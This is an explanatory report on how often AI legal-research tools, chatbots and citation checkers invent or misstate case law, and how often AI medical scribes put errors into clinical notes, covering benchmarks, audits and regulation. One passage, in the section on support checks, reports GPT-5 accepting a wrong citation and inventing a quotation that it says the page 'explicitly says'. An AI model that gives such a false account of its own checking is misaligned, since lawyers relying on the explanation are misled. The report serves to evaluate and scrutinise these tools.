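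The range of 17% to 33% therefore describes three products, on difficult questions, in the spring of 2024. People still quote it as if it were current. UNC Law Library wrote in June 2026 that legal research systems with retrieval do hallucinate, "at rates of 17%-33%". *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper about measuring invented citations, gives the range as the share of responses with false citations, although many of the answers counted in it cited real cases and described them wrongly. *Farris*, in which Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel produced the draft, shows that a legal publisher's tool can still invent quotations, but a single case doesn't establish how often this happens.

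### Newer tests of research products

The newest independent figures for Westlaw and Lexis come from *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested a narrower task, surveying the law of all fifty states at once. It put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to the features built for such surveys, such as whether a state lets people start a business while they draw benefits. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile each year.

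Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were right more often, but it missed 71% of the provisions. On a set of 24 questions, Lexis+ AI also changed 12 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

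Westlaw's tool often cited real statutes for its wrong answers. One question was whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The tool wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, in some cases relying on laws about deducting child support. Those laws do concern deductions from benefits, so a hurried reader could easily accept them.

There are reasons to treat the scores with care. Afane and colleagues were testing a research tool that their own group built, STARA, which scored well above the others at 83%. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so they had to shorten the background to each question. The answer key was also incomplete. They checked the 181 cases in which STARA had apparently found a law that did not exist, and in 135 of them STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed the provision. Correcting these raised STARA's score to 92%.

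They did not recheck the commercial tools in the same way because there were too many errors to read. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms and 3 of Lexis's 8 turned out to be right. A full correction could raise or lower either tool's score, because a tool currently gets a point for missing a provision that the government's lawyers also missed.

Other recent tests leave out the two big companies. In October 2025 the benchmarking firm Vals AI compared three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with human lawyers on 200 American research questions. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that all four AI systems did better than the lawyers. Vals AI collected the answers that July by sending each question once, with no follow-up, so the test did not cover how a lawyer would normally use the products. Legal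 IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing.

LexisNexis had also withdrawn from an earlier Vals study, in February 2025. It told Artificial Lawyer that an upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". That may be so, as it would be for almost any test of a product that changes every few months. But if vendors withdraw whenever they upgrade, buyers will never have independent test results for the version on sale.

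Thomson Reuters now publishes results from its own benchmark, CoCoBench. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026), Tyler Alexander, the company's vice president for the reliability of CoCounsel, describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's performance on 50 complex tasks. Using attorneys as reviewers is sensible, but the company owns both the product and the test, so the results are a vendor's claim until someone outside the company reproduces them.

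None of these results gives a current hallucination rate for the main Westlaw and Lexis research assistants. The state-law figures measure right and wrong answers on a different feature, so they cannot show whether the assistants have improved since 2024.

### Fabrication in free chatbots

Many people who file invented cases have no lawyer and no Westlaw subscription, so the relevant product for them is a free chatbot. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), all at Princeton, tested eight models, each of which had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point up to late 2025. They worked backwards from invented citations in court filings to 92 prompts that could have produced them, and gave every prompt to every model. They then looked up the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all, in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit.

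The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only citations that lead to no case or to a case with a different name. A real case cited for something it never held counts as correct, so the true error rates are higher.

The later models also put more citations in each document, which gave readers more to check. They cited less famous cases, and an invented case is harder to notice among real but unfamiliar ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other sources, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105.

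*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary for general readers, concludes that free and low-cost models are probably not fabricating less in legal work. The evidence supports this from mid-2024 to late 2025. Over the longer run, however, the fabrication rate fell, and GPT-5.1's is about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. The data also cover only one company's models and stop a year ago.

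The rate of invented citations now seems to depend heavily on the choice of model. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) put questions on Thai law to 33 models and checked every section of a statute that they cited from memory. The best models almost never invented one. GLM 5.3 Flash did so in 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training did so in 11.1%. The rate reached 23.8% among a group of small Thai models. Thai statutes differ from American case law, so these percentages do not carry over. Still, a litigant who uses a cheap model probably runs a much larger risk than a law firm with the best one, and is less able to check the result.

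### How LePhantomCite tests a checker

The larger part of the Princeton study is LePhantomCite, a benchmark that tests whether tools can catch the kinds of errors that AI writing tools make. Liu and colleagues took 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in them. They cut the briefs into short excerpts and kept 1,000, half of them with a planted error. Another 300 items are one-sentence accounts of what a case held, written by language models for an earlier study. The team checked all 300 in Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

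The best-scoring checkers were agents, meaning language models that can call other software, such as a database search, and choose their next step from the result. The Princeton agent begins by listing every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt. It can then look up a citation in CourtListener, open the judgment, search its text or search the web. After each action it updates the list, marking each item correct, hallucinated or pending. It must finish within 30 steps.

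One excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College* under a Westlaw number, but CourtListener had no match. The agent, running on GPT-5, searched the web, found a document from another federal case that cited *Walters* under the same number, and rightly marked the citation correct. This kind of evidence may become less reliable because judges now name invented cases in opinions sanctioning people for citing them.

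Liu and colleagues ran the agent with five models. They also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made agent, with the model Opus 4.8. The table gives the share of each kind of planted error that the two strongest systems caught.

| Planted error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Replaced the citation with one to a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 94% |
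| Mismatched name | Swapped in the name or the citation of another real case | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | Moved the page reference to an earlier page of the same judgment | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | Changed the meaning of the stated rule, or used a false account by a language model | 83% | 66% |

Overall, the GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% when GPT-5 worked without searching. Only 40.8% of the passages the agent flagged contained an error. Claude Code caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Someone who must not miss an error would prefer the GPT-5 agent, while a law clerk with a hundred briefs to screen might prefer Claude Code. For both systems, a smaller share of flags would be correct in a careful brief, because it has fewer errors to find.

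The perfect scores in the first row overstate how well the systems catch invented cases. Language models usually give invented cases plausible numbers in real series of law reports, as with *Varghese*, and such citations are harder to dismiss than citations to a series that does not exist. The altered quotations, however, are a severe test. One brief quoted a court as saying that a dispute "falls within those carve-outs", and the planted version read "resides within those exclusions". The quotations in *Fletcher* should be easier to catch, because nothing like them appeared in the judgments.

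Many of the GPT-5 agent's misses had mundane causes. In a sample that excluded wrong pages and misstated holdings, 37% of the misses happened because the agent ran out of steps, which it often wasted by repeating failed searches. Another 31% came from faults such as stopping before it had checked everything. These problems will probably get worse in longer documents. The excerpts had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000.

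The agent also found over ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. For example, one brief cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276. Finding these errors, which nobody had planted, is some evidence that the method works outside the benchmark.

### Case law behind paywalls

A checker can compare a citation only with the judgments it can open. American judgments are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener is free, but it failed to find about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of those citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering.

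The test set contained 132 of these citations, which the researchers left unaltered, so a checker that flags one has made a mistake. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated, apparently because it treated absence from the database as proof that a citation was invented. The GPT-5 agent flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. Claude Code did better because it searched for the judgment itself instead of its number, but this method leaves the number unchecked.

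Page references are the hardest to check. The official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the judgments the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text. In one run, the GPT-5 agent confirmed two quotations from a Supreme Court case, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but marked the page reference as pending because the free copy had no page marks. That was the right answer, although someone else still had to check the page.

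The same problem affects any study that uses a database to count fabrications. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* states in its full title that coverage determines the rate a study reports. A checker with an incomplete database will report more fabrications than one with a full database, even for the same brief. *NitiBench+* deals with this by excluding any citation that its collection of statutes can neither confirm nor rule out. A commercial checker could do the equivalent by reporting "not found" separately from "does not exist".

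Canada has gone further towards free access. Its nonprofit service CanLII carries judgments from every Canadian jurisdiction, and an Ontario tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge could not fairly expect the same of someone without a subscription. But CanLII did not allow automated access when Liu and colleagues wrote their summary, so free checking software could not use it.

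### Why the support check is less certain

Better access would not solve everything. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page and asked only whether it supported the claim. Verma, who works at Bloomberg, took about 2,750 real citations from court opinions and briefs and altered them, mainly by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one or by keeping the case and changing the page. The new page was on a related subject but usually did not support the claim.

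The 14 model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught wrong pages from the right case less often, 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They seem to have accepted a page if it was about the right topic.

One opinion cited a Third Circuit decision on Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that a court must analyse statements in context. Verma changed the cited page to one about competition among Atlantic City hotels. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation, wrote that the page "explicitly says" something to the effect of this rule, and quoted a sentence it had invented. It made a similarly confident statement for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. A lawyer who reads the checker's explanation instead of the page could be misled by the explanation as well as the citation.

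Verma then told the models to verify any quoted words and to confirm that the cited page supported the claim. This mostly made them flag more citations, whether valid or not. On court opinions, GPT-5's catch rate rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of valid citations it wrongly flagged rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 raised few false alarms under either instruction, but it missed about half of the wrong pages even under the stricter one.

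A wrong page number is often a harmless error, so these figures do not measure how well a model would catch a dangerous misstatement. Some of the altered pages probably supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. In early trials, Verma found signs that models do even worse on harder tests, where the substitute is a closely related case, such as one that criticises the original.

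When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors. The search has to allow for brackets, omitted words and variant spellings, or it will flag correct quotations.

There is no such shortcut for checking whether a source supports a claim, and giving the model more to read can make it less accurate. *CaseFacts* (2026) asked models to label 6,294 legal claims as supported, refuted or overruled. Models with unrestricted web search did worse than models working from memory, because the search returned precedents that had no authority. CourtListener does not help identify overruled claims either, since it does not show whether a case is still good law.

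### Commercial checkers and the reports they leave

Commercial products divide the work in the same way. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's column in the ABA Journal, describes seven. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI extracts the citations from a document, looks them up in public databases such as CourtListener and colour-codes each as valid or invalid. CiteSentinel, which starts at $19.99 a document, also checks only whether cases are valid. BriefCatch's RealityCheck adds AI analysis to its database lookup to find altered quotations and misdescribed holdings.

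The lookup is the dependable part if the database is large enough. The claims about quotations and holdings come from the vendors. Black describes what each product is meant to do but reports no tests, and neither the Princeton study nor Verma's includes any of the seven products. The two studies' results for general models are a reason to ask each vendor how many misdescribed holdings its product misses and how many valid citations it flags.

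Clearbrief, another of the seven, runs inside Microsoft Word and checks citations to both the case file and judgments. According to LawSites, it flags missing sources and formatting errors, and scores how closely each sentence matches its cited source in meaning. A low score suggests that the source may not support the sentence. The company says that its checker cannot hallucinate because it uses an older kind of AI that does not generate text. That rules out invented explanations like GPT-5's, but a score can still be wrong. The brief in *Farris* cited *Washington* for the opposite of what the court decided. Both texts discuss the same sentencing rule in the same vocabulary, so a measure of similar meaning might well rate them as a good match.

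Clearbrief also produces a PDF record of the check for the firm's files. It links to each citation and shows which problems the software flagged, how the associate or paralegal dealt with each one, and any notes on why they ignored a flag. The company is selling this to partners who sign briefs that others drafted, and who may not know whether anyone used AI. The record could also help a lawyer answer a show-cause order, since courts ask how someone verified the citations. Clearbrief's chief executive calls it proof that the partners met their ethical obligations, but no court has to accept that. The record cannot list an error that the software failed to flag, so a partner still has to read *Washington* to know whether it supports the argument.

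## Ontario's audit of twenty approved AI scribes

Lawyers who buy a citation checker mostly have to rely on the vendor's claims about what it catches. By contrast, Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before approving 20 vendors. Health-care providers have been able to buy from those vendors under its arrangement since April 2025. All 20 approved products made errors in the test. The results became public on 12 May 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a special report by Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence.

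### Two recordings and forty notes

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their products offline and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, which had both helped design the process, then judged whether each note summarised the conversation accurately and completely. Spence's office read the evaluators' comments and sorted the errors into types, but did not repeat the test.

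Nine of the 20 products fabricated information. Some notes included a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Others stated that there were "no masses found", or that the patient had anxiety, though the conversation covered neither. An invented "no masses found" is worrying because it reads like an examination result, and the next doctor may see no reason to repeat the examination. It could not have been a true finding that the doctor left unspoken, because the recording was simulated and no examination took place outside it.

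Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of their two notes, and six of those did so in both, so 23 of the 40 notes had this omission. The evaluators could find the omissions because they knew what the recordings contained.

### How the products passed

Approval had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, including generating comprehensive notes. In the second, Supply Ontario scored each bid out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to pass.

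| Criterion | Maximum score | Average score of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
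| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy accounted for 4% of the points and domestic presence for 30%. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor that scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls could still earn up to 407 points, 36 more than the 371 it needed to pass. A vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else, because the other criteria add up to exactly 371. Supply Ontario may have had good reasons to favour local companies, but under this scheme the quality of the notes could hardly affect who passed.

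Spence recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave these matters enough weight. That is a weak answer on accuracy if the mandatory criteria are the first-stage requirements, because vendors vouched for those themselves. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future, but cited security and privacy as the reason, not accuracy.

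Another weakness was that vendors produced the notes with no evaluator watching. Despite the signed statement, a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, or corrected a note by hand. Spence therefore recommended mandatory live demonstrations. Supply Ontario formally agreed to the recommendation but promised only to "consider" them. If any vendors did select or correct their notes, the published results make the products look better than they were.

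### What two recordings can show

Forty notes, two per product, are enough to establish that errors were common among the 20 approved products. If each product fabricated something in 5% of its notes, about two products would be expected to show a fabrication, but nine did.

Two notes per product are far too few to judge any single scribe. A scribe that fabricates something in one out of five notes has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of producing two notes without a fabrication, and one that does so in three out of four notes still has about a 6% chance. The 11 products with no reported fabrications may therefore be no better than the other nine, and a clinic could not sensibly use the results to choose between them.

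All the products were tested on the same two conversations, so their errors are not independent. If a doctor in one recording prescribed a drug whose name sounds like another, many products could have gotten that word wrong. The result for drugs therefore does not mean that scribes record the wrong drug in 60% of consultations. The audit does not name the drug or grade the errors by severity, so readers cannot tell a harmless mix-up from a dangerous one.

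Two recordings also cannot cover many accents, specialties or speech difficulties. Spence raises accents as a possible source of bias and notes that vendors had to describe how they control bias but did not have to supply any test results. Her counts may be too low, since they come from comments that evaluators wrote to score bids. An evaluator who had already marked a note down had little reason to list every error in it. Estimating how often a product errs requires counting the errors in many notes from real or realistic consultations.

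### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for public procurement, rejected Spence's conclusions. According to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, he said that the errors occurred only in testing and that doctors always review the notes before making a decision. He added that doctors who use scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week.

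All the errors in the audit come from the test, and Spence's office did not examine notes from real patients. But the test covered the same 20 vendors that Supply Ontario later approved, and Crawford's own figure for hours saved shows that doctors are using scribes. Spence had recently found that her own doctor was using one, and asked the doctor to check the transcript afterwards.

Crawford's point about review is harder to assess. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to check each note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Spence recommended building in this confirmation, and Supply Ontario replied that it would work with vendors to see whether it was feasible in future purchases. A compulsory sign-off would record who accepted a note, but it would not show how carefully they had read it or whether clinicians catch errors when they sign.

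Others objected that the audit was out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, points out that the products dated from 2024 and that better AI has appeared since. He also warns against pushing doctors back towards consumer tools that nobody manages. That worry is reasonable, because even a flawed list of approved products may be safer than no list. Falk is probably also right that the technology has improved. But Spence's recommendations on scoring and demonstrations concern future purchases, and Supply Ontario does not promise in its replies to retest the accuracy of the products already approved. Doctors therefore have no newer results from the agency showing how much those products have improved.

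### Are scribes in England medical devices?

Spence presents the United Kingdom as having stronger rules. She writes that in April 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, wrote on 31 August that 27 scribes were in use in England and that none was regulated as a medical device.

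Official documents show that the rule changed between the two accounts. NHS England first published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on 27 April 2025. *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a lawyer's summary from the time by Sinclair McAusland, describes scribes as medical devices if they produce summaries for a medical purpose. That October, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) made Class I registration a condition for joining a national list of suppliers. The list opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026).

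On 29 July 2026 the regulator took a different position. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters or suggests billing-style clinical codes for a clinician to review. It is a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to act without a clinician's review. A joint letter to health service leaders, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), confirmed this the same day. In its current guidance, NHS England asks for registration only "as applicable".

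An ordinary scribe in England therefore no longer needs to be registered as a medical device, but one with diagnostic features still does. Spence's description matched the rules when she published it but went out of date 11 weeks later. Stanciuc is right about ordinary scribes but wrong to extend the point to all scribes. The 19 suppliers on the original list had needed registration to be included.

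Registration never proved that a tool's notes were accurate. The MHRA's rules require certification by an outside body only for devices in Class IIa and above. Fortune (2025) reported that false information from an AI tool in the low-risk class, including a diagnosis, ended up in a patient's record after the practice apparently failed to correct it. The supplier list didn't involve a test like Ontario's either. Suppliers sent in documents and pre-recorded videos of up to three minutes for each feature, and officials checked the submissions for completeness. Ontario at least gave every product the same conversations and had clinicians read the results, which is how the products' errors came to light.

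Under the new ruling, whether a scribe is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends and advertises. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises consultations becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". An identical product without that claim is not a device. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar technologies could fall under different rules because of how they are marketed rather than how they work in practice.

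Nine of the twenty scribes in Ontario's audit fabricated information, in some cases adding referrals or tests to the treatment plan. The MHRA does not class a scribe as a medical device merely because it produces such output unintentionally, although it expects manufacturers to design against it. That leaves the clinician who reviews the note as the main safeguard. NHS England also asks each organisation to keep auditing its clinical documentation and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These audits could provide evidence from real consultations, which Ontario's test lacked, but only if organisations carry them out and publish the results.

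### Errors that patients found

Some evidence from real consultations comes from patients. Healthwatch England, the country's official patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* on 16 July 2026. The report draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people volunteered. Several patients told Healthwatch they had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One recognised a wrong diagnosis in a summary because they worked in health care, and had to ask for a correction.

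Stanciuc describes four more cases from the watchdog's warning. One scribe dropped a word from a test result, changing "null demyelination" to "demyelination", a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a fourth recorded advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Ontario's evaluators had also found wrong drugs, omissions and invented advice in simulated consultations. The similarity makes it harder to dismiss the Canadian results as a product of the test.

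The stories cannot show how often such errors happen, since people with a complaint are more likely to volunteer a story. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, offers a rough indication. Of the 141 who used scribes, 45 reported errors often or always, and 20 of those 45 described the implications as significant or worse. Yet 78 of the 141 rated the output better than standard notes. A note can be fuller than the one a hurried doctor would have typed and still contain a false line. The survey covers only errors that the doctors noticed.

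Patients are a poor substitute for a systematic check. In the Healthwatch poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve a scribe, but patients who don't know about one have less reason to read the note closely. Patients may also be unable to judge the note, as the demyelination case suggests. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content.

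Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. Ontario's test cannot settle this because it didn't include doctors' notes from the same two recordings.

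## A count of errors in notes from three AI scribes

Ontario's evaluators read only two notes per product, too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations. Nearly a third of the notes had at least one error that still counted after a deliberately hostile review. When the team changed the instruction for that review and recounted a sample, the result changed so much that it affects how to read every other error rate for these products.

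### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

No real patients took part. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians saw actors in a primary care setting, and another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the remaining 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. The planted details did not inflate the overall result, since 18% of the notes from those 30 consultations had an error, compared with 43% of the notes from the British recordings.

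Two of the scribes received replayed audio. The third, Scribe A, received a written transcript and produced two notes per consultation, each in a different format. None had access to a patient record. Fox and colleagues do not name the products.

The researchers searched for errors in three stages. First, the AI model Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes, it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and in the last it looked for any other errors. It found 13,678 possible errors. It also rated the importance of each one, and dropping the minor ones left 5,898.

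In the third stage, Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, each received every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. They were told to refute the candidate if they could defend doing so, and to reject it when in doubt. The two models agreed to uphold 423 candidates and reject 4,663. They split on 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those. That left 618 findings, about one in ten of the candidates reviewed at this stage.

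Some of the 618 findings are repeats, because several passes could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues had a model group together any findings that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors. A cruder grouping by similar wording gave between 352 and 529. Repeats don't affect the share of notes with an error, because each note counts only once. Of the 565 notes, 177 had an error (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

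The lack of a patient record probably raised this figure. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A man who introduced himself as John Smith was described as "a 32-year-old woman". Scribes also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date, which would be legitimate in a real clinic if the scribe knew the date of the visit. The team therefore excluded the 93 findings about invented identities and the 44 about invented dates, and the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%. The rate could still be different for a scribe connected to patient records, because a record could prevent other kinds of error too, or conflict with what the patient says.

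The recalculation also changed which product had the highest error rate. Scribe C had errors in 42.3% of its notes and Scribe B in 40.4%, but excluding errors in identities and dates, the rates were 30.3% for Scribe C and 31.9% for Scribe B. Scribe A had the lowest rate in both counts, though it worked from a transcript and so could not make speech-recognition errors.

### What the scribes got wrong

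The largest group, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and medication. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry might lead a doctor to withhold aspirin if the patient were having a heart attack.

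Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one call, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still has a physical examination section describing the rash. The scribe had presented the patient's history as the doctor's observation. Fox and colleagues traced 42 findings of this kind to ten consultations. They do not know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone, so they cannot give a rate.

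Other notes presented plans as completed. One recorded that the clinic had performed an ECG, a test of the heart's electrical activity, when reception had not yet arranged it. In another case, a doctor offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions.

One mistake did not fit any category in the published classifications. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note reads "Thumb spica applied". A check that only searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find the words and pass the claim. Two products made this mistake, but all 11 findings come from the same consultation and amount to about two distinct errors. This is enough to show that the error can happen, but not to estimate how often it does.

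A problem particular to Scribe A was that it left out the diagnosis. In one case, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. There were 53 such findings across both of the product's formats. The advice in such a note may be sound, but the next doctor cannot see the reason for it.

The team graded 476 of the 618 findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. Two filters had already removed most of the minor errors, so it does not follow that three-quarters of all scribe errors are critical.

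### The same candidates under another instruction

To measure how much of the count came from the review itself, Fox and colleagues sampled 115 notes with 1,295 candidate errors. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these candidates again, using the same notes, transcripts and settings but a different instruction.

The main count used a sceptical instruction that lists reasons to reject a candidate error, including paraphrase, justified clinical inference, normal documentation practice and lack of clinical importance. Under the replacement, a sign-off instruction, the test is whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note enters the record, even if it is minor or arguable.

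| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% |

All four rows are based on the same scribes' notes. With the sign-off instruction, Claude Opus 5 kept all 134 candidates that the panel had upheld and added 889 more. Both standards therefore include the clearest errors, but they have different thresholds for what else counts as an error.

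The count also depended on the model. GPT-5.5, working alone under the sceptical instruction, found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 raised the share of candidates upheld by only one percentage point. A vendor's statement that several models verified its error rate is therefore less informative than the instruction those models followed.

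The sceptical instruction also affects which kinds of error the panel upholds. In the full census, the panel upheld 32.2% of suspected errors in doses or measurements, which a reviewer can settle by comparing two numbers. It upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions and 4.5% of cases where a plan appeared as a completed action, because both require a judgement about what the note should contain or how firmly it should be worded. In the re-reviewed sample, the rate for text under the wrong heading changed most, from 4.3% upheld by the panel to 88.5% under the sign-off instruction. The census therefore probably undercounts errors of the same kind as the ECG and antibiotic errors.

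Whether 28% or 97% is the appropriate error rate depends on why a hospital is checking the notes. A hospital worried about patient safety has good reason to ignore a misplaced sentence, while one that wants accurate records has good reason to count it. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a rate quoted without its review standard. NHS England asks organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues found no agreed standard for producing one. Two suppliers could truthfully report 28% and 97% for the same set of notes.

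Error rates have varied similarly in vendors' own studies. In one study cited by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as unsupported. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%.

### What two clinicians made of the findings

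Models did all the counting, so the team asked clinicians to check samples of the results. Fox, a physician who had designed the study, reviewed 30 items without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. Fox judged 20 of the 21 verified findings among them to be genuine errors. Hannah Warren-Miell, a clinician with no other role in the study, reviewed a separate sample and accepted all 12 of its verified findings.

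The two samples also contained 13 candidates that the panel had rejected, nine for Fox and four for Warren-Miell. The clinicians judged all 13 genuine too. The team drew them from the 1,697 candidates that the panel had rated highly important but still rejected, so they were not typical rejections. The result suggests that the panel rejected many errors that a doctor would want corrected, and that 31.3% is near the low end of what a reasonable reviewer might find.

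Between them, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 alleged errors they saw, but they may simply have tended to agree with any allegation that came with a supporting quotation. Another check provides some evidence against this. Fox reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, called eight of them fair rejections, and could not judge the other two. Still, the samples contained no deliberately false allegations, and including a few would have tested this directly.

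The authors also have a commercial interest. They work at Composo and build tools for evaluating AI systems, so their business could benefit from their advice that buyers ask vendors how they measure errors. They used none of their own products in the count, and they published the prompts, the findings and the models' verdicts. They could not publish the notes because of restrictions in the scribe vendors' terms, and they keep the products anonymous. An outsider can repeat the method on new notes, for about $530 in model fees at this scale, but cannot recheck the original 565.

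### Errors per sentence, per note and per error

Published rates differ in their units as well as in their standards. Asgari and colleagues at Tortus AI reported that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained a hallucination. Because that rate is per sentence, it can't be compared directly with the finding that 31.3% of notes contained an error. The study is the largest of its kind, with 12,999 sentences annotated by fifty doctors, but the notes came from 18 experimental set-ups rather than one finished product.

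To compare the two, suppose a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independent of the others. The chance that all 30 are free of hallucinations is 0.9853 to the 30th power, or about 64%, so about 36% of such notes would contain at least one.

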